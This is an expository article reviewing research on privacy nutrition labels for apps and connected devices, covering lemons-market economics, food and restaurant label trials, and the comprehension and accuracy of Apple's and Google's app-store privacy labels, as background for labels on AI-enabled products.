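# Privacy and Security Labels for Apps and Connected Devices as a Model for Labels on AI-Enabled Products

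## What a consumer label is meant to do

A consumer label is a short, standardised statement about a product, shown so that buyers or users can compare products. The best-known example is the table of calories, fat and salt on packaged food. Since 2009, researchers, app stores and governments have tried to make similar labels for digital products. Their usual model is the privacy nutrition label, which lists in a fixed format what data a product collects, why, and who receives it. Some of these labels cover apps, and others cover connected devices, also called Internet of Things (IoT) devices, which are household or wearable products that communicate over a network, such as cameras, thermostats and speakers. More recently, the idea has been extended to AI-enabled products, meaning consumer products or apps in which a machine-learning model performs part of the function, whether the seller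 built the model or bought it.

All these labels are meant to help when a seller knows things about a product that the buyer cannot find out by looking at it. This imbalance harms careful sellers as well as buyers.

### Hidden quality and the market for lemons

The classic account of the harm is Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), an economics paper on what happens when used-car owners know which cars are bad ("lemons", in American slang) and buyers do not. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) gives a numerical example. A town has 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 lemons worth $1,000 each. A buyer who cannot tell them apart might offer the average, $1,500. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons remain and the price drops to about $1,000. Some people would pay $2,000 for a good car but cannot find one.

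Akerlof's own model has a worse outcome, in which no cars are sold. Car quality, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every sale could leave both sides better off. But at a price p, only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell. The average quality on offer is then p/2, which a buyer values at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p. Because this is less than the price, whatever the price is, nobody buys. Lowering the price does not help, because owners of the better cars then decline to sell. Akerlof counts the lost trade as a cost of dishonesty, in addition to what cheated buyers lose.

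A used car's quality is already fixed, but the maker of a new product chooses how good to make it. Suppose a camera maker can provide five years of security updates for $10 a unit, and buyers would pay $25 more for a camera that has them. If buyers cannot tell which cameras have them, cameras with and without updates sell at the same price, and a maker that provides updates earns $10 less on each. Anderson and Moore find this pattern in software, where buyers have no reason to trust vendors' claims about security, so vendors have little reason to spend money on it. They add that often even the vendor does not know how secure the software is. Such a vendor has nothing to disclose until somebody tests the software. *Why We Can't Be Bothered to Read Privacy Policies* (Vila, Greenstadt and Molnar, 2003) applies the lemons argument to websites, where visitors cannot tell which sites respect their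 privacy.

Akerlof lists several remedies that markets provide: guarantees, which move the risk to the seller; brand names, which let disappointed customers retaliate by shopping elsewhere; and licences and certificates. Guarantees and brand names work best when the buyer eventually discovers the fault. A diner usually notices a bad hamburger, but the owner of a smart thermostat may never learn that its maker sells records of when the house is empty. This makes data practices a harder case than used cars.

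In theory, careful sellers should publish the facts voluntarily. If disclosure is free and buyers can verify it, the best seller gains by disclosing. Buyers then think worse of everyone who stays silent, so the next best seller discloses too, and so on down to the worst. Economists call this unravelling. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment with a laboratory market for AI systems, summarises earlier research on unravelling. It is often incomplete, because sellers disclose selectively, bury bad news or make the information needlessly complex.

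Cooper (2023), in *Does Privacy Want to Unravel?*, observes that firms readily advertise low prices but hesitate to advertise their data practices. The reason could be a lemons market, in which buyers cannot tell which products protect their privacy. It could also be that consumers do not want privacy enough to reward it, or something in between. A label can fix only a lack of information. If buyers are indifferent to privacy, even an accurate and perfectly clear label will not change sales. But unchanged sales would not confirm Cooper's suspicion that buyers are indifferent, because they may not have noticed the label.

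### Formats, and who stands behind them

Labels come in four basic formats:

- A descriptive label lists facts without judging them, as the nutrition table on the back of a food package does.
- A graded label places a product on a scale, such as colours, letters or stars. Restaurants in Los Angeles County display a letter grade for hygiene in the window.
- A seal is a mark that is either present or absent and shows that a product met a minimum standard. The Energy Star mark on American refrigerators is one.
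- A layered label has a short first layer on the package or page and a longer second layer behind a link or QR code. The European Union's energy label for refrigerators has a QR code that leads to a public database.

The formats can be combined, and the European energy label is also graded, from A to G. A descriptive label leaves shoppers to weigh the information themselves, while a grade reflects a weighting that somebody chose in advance. France's Nutri-Score, a letter from A to E on the front of food packages, is based on a British nutrient score. The British score gives up to 10 points each for energy, sugar, saturated fat and sodium, then subtracts up to 5 each for fibre, protein, and fruit, vegetables and nuts, so a fixed amount of fibre cancels a fixed amount of salt. Nutritionists can check such a formula against rates of disease, but nobody has an equivalent check for how much location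 tracking a short retention period should cancel. A seal avoids some of that trouble but hides every difference among the products that pass.

A label in any format can be self-declared, meaning the seller or developer fills it in without an outside check, or verified by a third party, meaning an independent body tests or audits the claims. Food manufacturers fill in their own nutrition tables, few of which American authorities check, while county inspectors assign the Los Angeles grades. The difference matters because, by the lemons argument, a careless seller who faces no consequences for a false label will print the same label as a careful one, and buyers will still be unable to tell their products apart.

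Outside checks also have weaknesses. Anderson and Moore report Benjamin Edelman's finding that about 3% of websites were malicious, compared with about 8% of those certified by one large vendor. Dubious companies were keener than reputable ones to buy a certificate, and any company could choose the most lenient certifier. Inspection grades can mislead even when businesses cannot choose their inspector, as with public restaurant inspections. Daniel Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), a study of more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions, found serious flaws in grading. In New York, inspectors differed so much that the grades were unreliable.

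### From the label to an effect

For a label to work in the most obvious way, it has to be true, and shoppers have to see it, understand it, believe it and choose differently because of it. Sellers then have to respond to those choices. The losses at each step compound. If half of all shoppers notice a label and half of those understand it, the label can inform the choices of only a quarter of shoppers.

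A trial in French supermarkets measured several of these steps at once. *Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases* (Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2020) compared four labels competing for government approval. In the autumn of 2016, the research teams put 1.9 million stickers on 1,266 products in 40 randomly chosen stores, ten for each label, and left 20 more stores as controls. The researchers used loyalty card data to track purchases. In some stores, interviewers also asked shoppers whether they had noticed the labels, and had them rank three foods by nutritional quality, once before the labels were introduced and once while they were in place.

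| Label | What it shows | Noticed it | Ranked foods correctly, before → during | Purchases of the healthiest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutri-Score | One coloured letter, A to E | 48% | 56% → 89% | Up 14% |
| SENS | One of four coloured symbols, with advice on how often to eat the food | 46% | 65% → 79% | No reliable change |
| Nutri-Repère | Amounts of each nutrient, in one colour | 37% | 61% → 21% | No reliable change |
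| Nutri-Couleurs | The same amounts, each coloured red, amber or green | 31% | 61% → 28% | Up 8% (weak evidence) |
| Control stores | No front label | – | 55% → 52% | – |

Shoppers ranked foods less accurately with the two labels that broke the information down by nutrient than with the ordinary table on the back of the package. A single verdict worked far better. However, Nutri-Score had no effect on purchases of the least healthy third of foods, and the nutritional quality of the labelled foods shoppers bought improved by only 2.5%, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Shoppers can also notice and understand a label without changing what they buy. They noticed SENS nearly as much as Nutri-Score and understood it fairly well, but it had almost no effect on their purchases.

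How prominently a label appears can matter as much as its content. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp cut purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to other restaurants. A prominent alert, triggered by the same low scores, cut them by a further 9%. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to earn a second one, which suggests that some improved their hygiene.

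The best-known evidence on sellers comes from Los Angeles County, which introduced grade cards for restaurants in January 1998 after a television report used hidden cameras in their kitchens. Inspectors had been visiting for years, but the cards let customers see the results. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), found that a restaurant's revenue had not varied with its hygiene score before the cards. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B, and the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. This is the lemons argument in reverse, since restaurants had a financial reason to keep their kitchens clean once customers could recognise the clean ones.

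A label may change what sellers do even when few customers read it. In *Ask the Experts*, Emami-Naeini, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) asked 22 privacy and security specialists what belongs on a label for connected devices. The specialists chose some items that they expected only other experts to understand, mostly so that outsiders could hold companies to account. If a manufacturer has to publish an end date for security updates, reviewers can compare that date across products and regulators can test the claim, so the manufacturer may choose a later date before publishing it. For a label to work this way, it must be public and accurate, but it hardly matters whether shoppers can understand it at a glance. Detail that would clutter a package can therefore go in a second layer of the label.

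### Ways of testing a label

Comprehension questions are the simplest test. Researchers show people a label and ask what it means, or which of several products is better. This measures whether people can use the label when shown it, but not whether they would look at it on their own. In the French stores, 89% could rank foods with Nutri-Score, but only 48% had noticed it on the shelf.

Studies of stated intentions ask people which product they would choose. These studies are inexpensive and can test labels that do not exist yet, and researchers can change one item at a time to see how the answers change. But respondents do not have to act on their answers, and the question draws their attention to the label. Dubois and colleagues cite a review of food-label studies in which labels helped people identify healthier products, but the effects on what they chose were small and the effects on what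 they ate were indistinguishable from zero.

Some surveys add hypothetical prices to estimate willingness to pay, which is how much more a person would pay for one version of a product than for another. Participants might choose between a $100 camera that shares its recordings and a $120 camera that does not. Including prices makes participants weigh features against money and lets researchers compare very different features on one scale. Because participants don't spend real money, they probably overstate what they would pay. The estimates are therefore more reliable for ranking features than for predicting what people will pay.

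Experiments with real purchases remove that objection, though not all the others. Dubois and colleagues compare their supermarket trial with a French laboratory study by Crosetto and colleagues, in which people shopped from a catalogue of 290 foods, knowing that they would have to buy some of what they picked. They then shopped again from the same catalogue with labels added. Nutri-Score improved the nutritional score of their baskets by 2.65 points, compared with 0.142 in the supermarkets. Across the four labels, the effects were about 17 times as large in the laboratory, even though real money was at stake in both studies. The laboratory shoppers had seen the same catalogue without labels minutes earlier, every product had a label, and they knew that researchers were watching. Nutri-Score still came first in both studies, and the two sets of results were strongly correlated (0.82). Experiments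 of this kind can therefore identify the better design, but they are poor predictors of how much difference it will make.

Market data, such as sales, revenue or app downloads, record what people do when they are not thinking about a study, and can also capture how sellers respond. But it is hard to tell from these data whether a label caused a change. The French trial dealt with this by assigning labels to stores at random. Usually a label is introduced everywhere at once, so researchers have to find a comparison group that shows what would have happened without it.

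Los Angeles shows how that can go wrong. Jin and Leslie knew that higher inspection scores might only mean that inspectors had become more lenient once a grade hung in the window. They therefore turned to hospital records, and concluded that the cards had cut admissions for food poisoning by 20% compared with the rest of California. The figure became a standard argument for simple public grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the records from five years to 26 and found a large salmonella outbreak in Southern California that had peaked before the cards existed. Jin and Leslie's method also showed the same "effect" in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

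Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that hospital admissions had still declined relative to central and northern California, but conceded that the decline was insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rules might have improved restaurants in nearby counties too. The outbreak is the simpler explanation, since admissions were already falling years before the first grade card went up. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, so the evidence that customers responded to the grades still stands. It is less certain that kitchens became cleaner, because without the hospital figures, part of the rise in scores could be due to more generous inspectors.

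## The first privacy nutrition labels and their tests

Privacy nutrition labels grew out of research on website privacy policies. In 1998, the US Federal Trade Commission reported that 85% of websites collected personal information but only 14% gave any notice of how they used it. A year later, about 80% of the leading sites had a privacy policy, but few people could use them. *Designing Privacy Notices* (Kelley, 2012) cites McDonald and Cranor's estimate that reading the policies of the sites a person visits would take 244 hours a year.

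### Turning policies into a grid

Kelley, Bresee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University proposed a one-page replacement for written privacy policies in *A "Nutrition Label" for Privacy* (2009). They started from the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a 2002 web standard that let a site publish its policy in a form software could read. P3P distinguishes 17 categories of data, 12 purposes and six kinds of recipient. An earlier tool from the same university, the P3P Expandable Grid, showed all of these in a table with rows and columns that readers could expand for more detail. In user tests it did not outperform ordinary written policies, so the designers began to cut it down.

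The designers took the box, bold title and thick dividing lines from the nutrition table on food packages, and tested successive drafts on focus groups of seven to 11 people. One draft had separate columns for profiling that was linked to a person's identity and profiling that was not. It had a "mixed" symbol, meaning that visitors could opt in or out of some uses of their data, but no symbol for data that a site did not collect or use. The final version merges the two profiling columns, drops the mixed symbol and marks what a site does not do. It has ten rows for types of data, such as location or health information, five columns for uses and two for recipients.

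Privacy Patterns' *Privacy Labels*, an entry in an online catalogue of privacy designs, describes the four symbols that fill the 70 cells. Dark red means the site uses the data in this way, and light blue means it does not. A red square marked "opt out" means the site does so unless the visitor objects, and a blue one marked "opt in" means it does so only if the visitor agrees. Readers can therefore recognize heavy data use at a glance from the amount of dark red. In a laboratory test with 24 people, participants found information faster and more accurately with the label than in written policies, and enjoyed the task more.

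### Five formats compared

The larger test came a year later. Kelley, Cesca and colleagues (2010) summarised their study, *Standardizing Privacy Notices*, in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Privacy Papers for Policy Makers* (2010), a collection of research for officials. They recruited 764 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, paid each one 75 cents for about 15 minutes, and randomly assigned them to one of five formats:

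- the full grid (188 people)
- a shorter grid, which left out the rows for data the site did not collect and listed them in a sentence underneath (167)
- a short text that put the same information into standard phrases (169)
- a company's full written policy (162)
- a layered policy, with a summary that led to the full text (78)

Participants answered 15 questions with the policy in front of them. They could answer the easy questions by reading a single row or column of the grid, while harder ones required reading a row and a column together. For the last group of questions, participants compared two companies' policies.

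Participants gave significantly more correct answers with all three standardised formats than with the full policy. They were also 26% to 32% faster than with the full policy and 22% faster than with the layered one. The full grid did best, but the short text also beat the full policy, so the gain did not depend on a table. Privacy Patterns reports that layering improved on the full text only when the policy was also rewritten. Participants preferred the standardised formats for comparing companies, and one reader of the full text called it "torture to read and understand".

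The test favored the labels in one respect, because its questions covered exactly the facts that the grid had room for. Even so, participants found the comparisons difficult in every format, although labels are meant for comparing products. After reading only one policy, people in all five groups felt confident that they had understood it, including those whose format produced the most wrong answers. Asking people only whether a notice was clear would therefore not have revealed the difference in accuracy between formats.

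Standardisation alone did not produce the grid's advantage over earlier formats, which probably came from the rounds of redesign. *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats* (McDonald, Reeder and colleagues, 2009) tested six companies' policies on 749 internet users, who read either the ordinary text, a layered version, or a bulleted report that software generated from P3P. Participants could not reliably understand the companies' practices in any of the three formats, and they disliked all three about equally. Those who read layered policies answered faster but less accurately. A regulator who simply orders companies to use a standard form should therefore not expect the same gain as the grid achieved.

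### A checklist in an app store

Smartphones gave the researchers a setting where people constantly choose between similar products. Google's Android system listed an app's permissions, meaning the data and phone functions it could use, but only after the user pressed the download button. The wording was also hard to understand. When Kelley interviewed 20 Android users, several took "read phone state and identity" to mean that the app would notice when they were on a call. One thought "identity" might refer to the phone company and said, "Hopefully not like who you are."

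Kelley, Cranor and Sadeh (2013), in *Privacy as Part of the App Decision-Making Process*, replaced that list with a short checklist headed "Privacy Facts". It had checkboxes for eight types of information and for advertising and analytics. They placed it on the app's page in the store, between the description and the reviews, where people would see it while still deciding.

Participants role-played choosing apps, picking one of two in each of six categories. One app in each pair asked for fewer permissions. In four categories the two apps were otherwise closely matched, with four stars and similar download counts and reviews. The other two pairs tested how people chose when the apps also differed in other ways. One of the music apps was a well-known brand with 50 million downloads, and the flight trackers had different star ratings. Twenty people did the task in a laboratory and 366 did it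 online. Some of the online group saw a third version, with the old permissions list moved onto the app's page, to separate the effect of position from that of wording and format.

| Category | Old list, after the download button | Old list, on the app's page | Privacy Facts checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word game | 41% | 50% | 61% |
| Calorie tracker | 56% | 73% | 73% |
| Twitter reader | 25% | 35% | 53% |
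| Document scanner | 73% | 63% | 60% |
| Music (famous brand) | 18% | 23% | 29% |
| Flight tracker (unequal ratings) | 41% | 37% | 35% |

*Share of online participants who chose the app with fewer permissions.*

In three of the four matched pairs, the checklist moved many people towards the less intrusive app. In the fourth, the document scanners, the shift was towards the more intrusive app. Where the information appeared explains part of the move towards less intrusive apps. For the calorie trackers, moving the old list had as much effect as replacing it with the checklist, while for the Twitter readers the new format accounted for most of the change. If the three groups were about equal in size, with some 120 people in each, chance could easily produce a gap smaller than about 11 to 13 percentage points. The scanner result is therefore borderline, as is the rise for the less intrusive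 music app. Whatever the display, a large majority still chose the more intrusive music app, and most people chose the more intrusive flight tracker.

The laboratory sessions suggest why the original list had so little influence. Of the ten people who used it there, four never looked at it and one compared permissions in a single category. The average viewing time was 3.19 seconds. Those who had the checklist noticed it more but did not always care about it. One said that ratings and usefulness mattered more, and another that it counted only when it was "the only thing to distinguish between the two apps". Kelley drew the same conclusion for designers, that privacy information influences choices most when the options are similar.

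### Shoppers who spent real money

Participants in a role play choose apps without spending money, but *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (Tsai, Egelman and colleagues, 2011) tested real purchases. Participants came to a laboratory and used their own credit cards to buy a pack of batteries and a sex toy, which the researchers chose because the second purchase is more privacy-sensitive than the first. The researchers gave them a fixed sum to cover the cost and let them keep whatever they did not spend, so they had a reason to choose cheaper shops.

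Shoppers searched for each product with Privacy Finder, a search engine from Carnegie Mellon that could read P3P policies. One group saw a privacy rating of up to four green squares beside each site in the results. A second group saw no rating. A third saw similar icons for something irrelevant, the site's accessibility to people with disabilities, to check whether shoppers simply preferred any site with more green squares. Shoppers who saw privacy ratings were more likely to buy from the better-rated sites, even though these charged more. They paid a premium of about 60 cents, or 4%, on a purchase of around $15.

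This is the best early evidence that a privacy label can change purchases, but it comes from a graded label, so people did not have to compare two nutrition grids of 70 cells each. Tests of the grid measured whether people could find facts in it.

The 60 cents is also a poor measure of what privacy is worth to people. *What is Privacy Worth?*, by Acquisti, John and Loewenstein in the same Future of Privacy Forum collection, found that the value people place on privacy depends heavily on whether they already have it. In one experiment, they gave some shoppers an anonymous $10 gift card and offered to swap it for a $12 card that would record their purchases. About half kept the anonymous card. Other shoppers started with the $12 card and were offered the reverse swap, and only about a tenth gave up $2 for anonymity. Tsai measured the premium among shoppers who started with no particular protection,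 so it may be too low.

These ratings also depend on policies that the sites wrote about themselves. In *Token Attempt*, Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010) checked the compact P3P policies that sites sent with their cookies and found errors at 11,176 of 33,139 sites. Internet Explorer blocked some cookies from sites without a compact policy, and many sites had copied code that satisfied the browser but didn't describe their practices. Microsoft eventually dropped support for P3P, which left Privacy Finder and the automatic version of the grid without a source of data. Apple still adopted the idea of a privacy label for apps in 2020, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon went on to design one for connected devices.

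### The case against disclosure

Omri Ben-Shahar, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that better privacy notices can help at all. In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016), he and Adam Chilton showed people a privacy notice before an online survey with questions about sexual behaviour. Some respondents saw a conventional policy, while others saw either a version rewritten according to the usual advice on clarity or a warning box that set out the main risks to their data. Neither the rewriting nor the box had much effect on how well respondents understood the terms, what they expected to happen to their data, or how much they revealed.

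The result fits a broader argument that Ben-Shahar had made with Carl Schneider in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They argue that mandated disclosure, meaning laws that require sellers to inform people facing complex and unfamiliar decisions, nearly always fails to improve those decisions, in fields as different as mortgages, medical consent and privacy.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that simplifying disclosures does not make them work, for two reasons. Shortening a complex matter loses something important, and even if each notice is short, there are too many notices. They call the second problem accumulation, and the timing results from 2010 illustrate it. If labels cut McDonald and Cranor's 244 hours of reading by the full 32%, a conscientious person would still have about 166 hours of reading a year. Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that disclosure laws do harm, because they are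 easy to pass and let legislators avoid rules that would protect people directly.

Other researchers share some of this pessimism. The Behavioural Insights Team (2019), a British organisation that applies behavioural science to policy, reviewed techniques for improving contract terms and privacy policies. It classed the evidence for summary tables, shorter terms and simpler language as "mixed", but was more positive about presenting information in short chunks at the right time. Sprigman and Tontrup (2024), in *Privacy Decision-Making and the Effects of Privacy Choice Architecture*, argue from three experiments that privacy notices fail because of a cognitive error. If they are right, clearer wording will not be enough. Waldman (2018), in *Privacy, Notice, and Design*, warns that the look of a notice can mislead readers as well as inform them, which is a reason for caution about the finding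 that people liked the grid.

Ryan Calo's *Against Notice Skepticism in Privacy* (2012) defends disclosure, arguing that critics have mostly shown the failure of long texts. A phone camera's shutter sound, for example, gives bystanders notice without requiring them to read anything. Oren Bar-Gill's *Defending (Smart) Disclosure* (2015) accepts much of the criticism but argues that two forms of disclosure could work. Consumers could get a single simple score, or intermediaries such as comparison sites could get detailed data and interpret it for them. Zarsky's *Serious Notice* explores the use of intermediaries for privacy policies. Tsai's green squares fit the idea of a single score fairly well. They also meet the objection about accumulation, since a score in a list of search results gives shoppers no extra document to read.

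Richard Craswell's *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures* (2013) objects to how critics evaluate disclosures, because comprehension tests can reveal little about disclosures meant to push sellers into offering better products. The usual version of this argument holds that a minority of careful readers is enough to discipline sellers. But *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), by Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, tracked the browsing of software shoppers and found that only one or two in 1,000 opened the licence agreement. This finding does not show how many people would read a label next to the price, but it is a serious problem for any label that people have to click to see.

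### Comparing products, or reacting to one notice

The experiments' apparently contradictory results mostly reflect differences in what participants could do with the information. Tsai's shoppers could buy the same batteries from another shop for a few cents more, and participants in the app study could choose another app of the same kind. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's respondents had no rival survey with better privacy terms, so those who disliked the notice could only hold back answers or leave. The same people could have behaved both ways, because a mild preference for privacy is enough to decide between near-identical packs of batteries but too weak to make someone abandon a task they have already begun. Similarly, the checklist in the app study changed many people's choices when the apps were alike but did not persuade a majority to give up a famous brand.

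Comparison may also help people understand what a fact means. The psychologist Christopher Hsee showed this in 1996 with two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only the intact dictionary offered $24, and people who saw only the torn one offered $20. People who saw both offered $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one, because only then could they tell that 10,000 entries was not many. Similarly, few readers can judge from one company's statement alone whether it is unusual to share contact details with marketing partners.

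The findings on comprehension are harder to reconcile. Kelley's team found that a better format improved understanding, while Ben-Shahar and Chilton found that it made almost no difference. The tasks also differed here. Kelley's participants in 2010 were given questions and searched the policy for the answers. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's survey respondents came across the notice on their way to something else, and could answer correctly only if they had chosen to pay attention to it. The survey is closer to how most people encounter a privacy notice.

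In *Timing Is Everything?* (2009), Egelman, Tsai and colleagues came closest to testing the role of comparison directly. They again had people shop in a laboratory, but some saw the privacy ratings beside the search results, and others saw them only after clicking through to a particular shop. Shoppers paid a larger premium for privacy when they saw the ratings early. The timing mattered less for those who were willing to visit several shops before buying and could therefore compare the ratings themselves.

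## Apple's and Google's app labels: whether people understand them and whether they are accurate

In December 2020, Apple's App Store became the first large marketplace to require privacy nutrition labels, and Google Play followed in 2022. Both stores put the label on an app's page, where people can see it while choosing an app, as Kelley and colleagues had done with their checklist. Both labels are descriptive, layered and self-declared. Each store also sets its own definitions, which determine what a developer can honestly leave off the label.

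### Apple's three groups

Apple's *App privacy details on the App Store*, a guide for developers, lists 35 types of data in 16 categories. The "location" category, for example, has a precise and a coarse type, and "user content" includes photos, messages and customer support requests. For each type, developers choose from six purposes: third-party advertising, their own advertising or marketing, analytics, personalisation, making the app work, and "other". The label then sorts the data into three groups:

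- "Data Used to Track You" is data that the developer or a partner combines with data from other companies' apps, websites or shops to target or measure advertising, or passes to a data broker.
- "Data Linked to You" is data tied to a person's identity, for instance through an account or a device.
- "Data Not Linked to You" is data that the developer has stripped of such ties and does not try to reconnect.

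The same data can appear in more than one group. The first layer shows the categories in each group and leaves out empty groups. Tapping "See Details" opens a second layer, which lists specific types of data by purpose.

Apple defines tracking more narrowly than most people would. Its definition doesn't cover a company that targets advertising using only data from its own apps. In August 2022, the Apple label for Google Maps listed data used for third-party advertising but had no tracking group.

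The definition of "collecting" is also narrow. It means sending data off the device and keeping it readable for longer than it takes to answer the request, so data that an app processes only on the phone does not count, however sensitive. Developers can also omit data that people knowingly submit in an occasional, optional form, provided that nobody uses it for advertising. If an app has a free text box, its developer need only declare "Other User Content", even if people type in their medical history. Apple's Translate app uses this category for the text people want translated, according to Apple's *About privacy information on the App Store*. An AI chatbot receives most of its data through a free text box, so this one entry could cover nearly everything its users write.

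### Google's Data safety section

Google lists 38 types of data in 14 categories, with seven purposes. Its label has two main groups. "Data collected" is data the app sends off the phone, and "data shared" is data that goes to a third party, including another app on the same phone. If a group has four or more categories, the first layer shows the names of two and the number of others, as in "Location, Personal info and 9 others". If a group is empty, the label shows a statement such as "No data shared with third parties". In the second layer, users have to tap each category to see its purposes.

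Google's label also covers security, which Apple's does not. It shows whether the app encrypts data on its way to the server and whether users can ask the developer to delete their data. Developers can pay an approved laboratory for a security review and display a badge if the app passes.

The exceptions are extensive. Developers do not have to declare data as collected if it stays on the phone, or if end-to-end encryption makes it unreadable to everyone but the sender and recipient. If a server uses data only briefly, in memory, to answer a request, developers must enter that data on the form, but the store does not display it. Data does not count as shared if it is fully anonymous, if it goes to a "service provider" working on the developer's behalf, if the law requires the transfer, or if the user started or agreed to the transfer.

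### One app with two labels

Lin, Birrell, Juneja and Lorrie Cranor of Carnegie Mellon compared the two designs in August 2022. For *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023), they showed participants the labels of the social network Tumblr, which illustrate the differences.

| | Apple's label for Tumblr | Google's label for Tumblr |
|---|---|---|
| Data going to other companies | Four categories used to track you, including location | "No data shared with third parties" |
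| Location | Coarse location, linked to you, for personalisation and making the app work | Not listed |
| Device identifiers | Linked to you, for purposes including personalisation | Collected, for purposes including advertising or marketing |
| Data not linked to you | Group left out because it is empty | No such group |
| Deletion | No such item | Users cannot request it |

From Tumblr's privacy labels, an iPhone user would conclude that the app passes on data for advertising, while an Android user would conclude that it passes on nothing. Both labels could be correct, because Google does not count a transfer as sharing if the user has agreed to it. However, Tumblr later added location to its Google label, so the earlier version may have wrongly left it out.

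Such differences are common. *PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Khandelwal and colleagues of more than 100,000 apps available in both stores. About 60% of the apps reported different practices in each store. Anyone comparing an iPhone app with an Android app therefore cannot tell from the labels alone which is more private.

### What people take the words to mean

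*How Usable Are iOS App Privacy Labels?* (2022) was the first detailed test of Apple's label. Zhang, Feng and colleagues interviewed 24 iPhone users, most of whom did not know that the labels existed. After seeing examples, the participants found the labels useful, but some thought they were vague and many did not trust them. Participants also misunderstood the names of Apple's data groups, especially "Data Used to Track You" and "Data Not Linked to You", and of categories such as "user content" and "identifiers".

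Lin and colleagues repeated much of this study with 12 iPhone users and added 12 Android users, who saw Google's labels for the same three apps. In interviews lasting about an hour, participants explored the labels on their own phones, explained the terms and answered factual questions.

| Phrase | Explained correctly | Mistakes or partial answers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple: data used to track you | 1 of 12 | Following the phone's location; recording how people use the app |
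| Apple: data linked to you | 8 of 12 | Missing the connection to a person's identity |
| Apple: data not linked to you | 11 of 12 | Data that the app does not collect |
| Google: data shared | 9 of 12 | Only data that the company sells |
| Google: data collected | 8 of 12 | Data stored on the phone |
| Google: data encrypted in transit | 4 of 12 | Compressing the data; making it anonymous |
| Google: users can request deletion | 10 of 12 | Third parties could still use the deleted data |

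With 12 people in each group, a difference of one or two answers means little, but participants clearly did not understand "track". The scores for "shared" and "collected" overstate how well participants understood Google's label. They knew the ordinary meaning of these words, but most of their definitions did not allow for Google's exceptions, and most participants were surprised when they read what the label leaves out. A familiar word with an unfamiliar definition may do more harm than an obscure word, because people have no reason to look up the familiar one.

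The layout also confused users. Apple's label for Google Maps had no tracking group, yet ten of the 12 iPhone users believed that the app tracked them. Some may not have realised that a missing group meant "none", and one asked for "a clear, bold statement". Distrust probably contributed too, since three Android users doubted the explicit statement that Google Maps shared no data. The main problem with Google's label was that the purposes of data use were hidden. Only two of the 12 Android users found which of Tumblr's data was used for advertising or marketing. Apple's label shows the purposes, but half of the iPhone users could not explain why the same kinds of data appeared under several headings.

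Android users liked the security items, and all of them noticed the security review badge for Google Maps, which eleven found helpful. One said it made the app feel safer, but whether the app really was safer was "another story". That caution was justified, because Google warns developers that the review may not check the accuracy of their data declarations. People could therefore trust a whole label because of a laboratory test that did not examine most of it.

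Lin and colleagues suggested returning to a grid that shows types of data against purposes, as the first privacy nutrition labels did. Zhang, Klucinec and colleagues tested a version for phones in *Exploring Expandable-Grid Designs to Make iOS App Privacy Labels More Usable* (2024). They showed 200 online participants either Apple's label or a colour-coded grid that expanded to show more detail. People with the grid answered key privacy questions faster and more accurately. A better layout therefore helps people find what a label contains, but it cannot help them if the label is wrong or its definitions exclude what they want to know.

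Whether people look at the labels also matters. None of the 12 Android users and only two of the 12 iPhone users named the labels as a place to find out about an app's data before the interviewers showed them any. Afterwards, 23 of the 24 said they would look at labels in future. Such stated intentions often fail to predict behaviour, especially when people state them after an hour discussing privacy with a researcher.

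### Why developers get their own labels wrong

A developer has to know what the app does with data and then translate that into the store's terms, and developers make mistakes at both steps. *Matcha* (Li, Cranor and colleagues, 2024) builds on an earlier study of 12 iOS developers who created labels for Apple's store. Those developers forgot some of the data they collected, misunderstood "linked to you", and mishandled optional data collection and the rules on data stored only on the phone. They also underestimated what third-party libraries did. These libraries, also called SDKs, are ready-made software that developers add to an app for tasks such as logging in users or showing advertisements. A library can collect data without the developer having written any code for it.

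Experience may not solve the translation problem. Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Balebako and colleagues in which people sorted examples of data sharing into fixed categories. Even privacy experts differed greatly in how they understood the categories.

Matcha, the tool that Li and colleagues built for Google's label, works inside the program developers use to write Android apps. It searches the code for places where the app reads or transmits user data, and prompts the developer to confirm each one and explain its purpose. If an app sends search queries to a server, for example, Matcha shows the developer the lines that read and transmit the query, and the developer selects "in-app search history" from a list. The tool also recognises popular libraries and fills in what their makers have disclosed. The developer can correct these entries before Matcha produces a file for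 Google's form.

Twelve developers labeled their own apps with Google's form and with Matcha, and 11 produced a more accurate label with Matcha. This suggests that many errors in labels are honest mistakes, because the tool's reminders would not correct deliberate ones. But people who volunteer for such a study are probably more conscientious than average, so it cannot show how many of the inaccurate labels in the store are honest mistakes. In early trials of Matcha, some developers were so confident about their own apps that they rejected correct suggestions.

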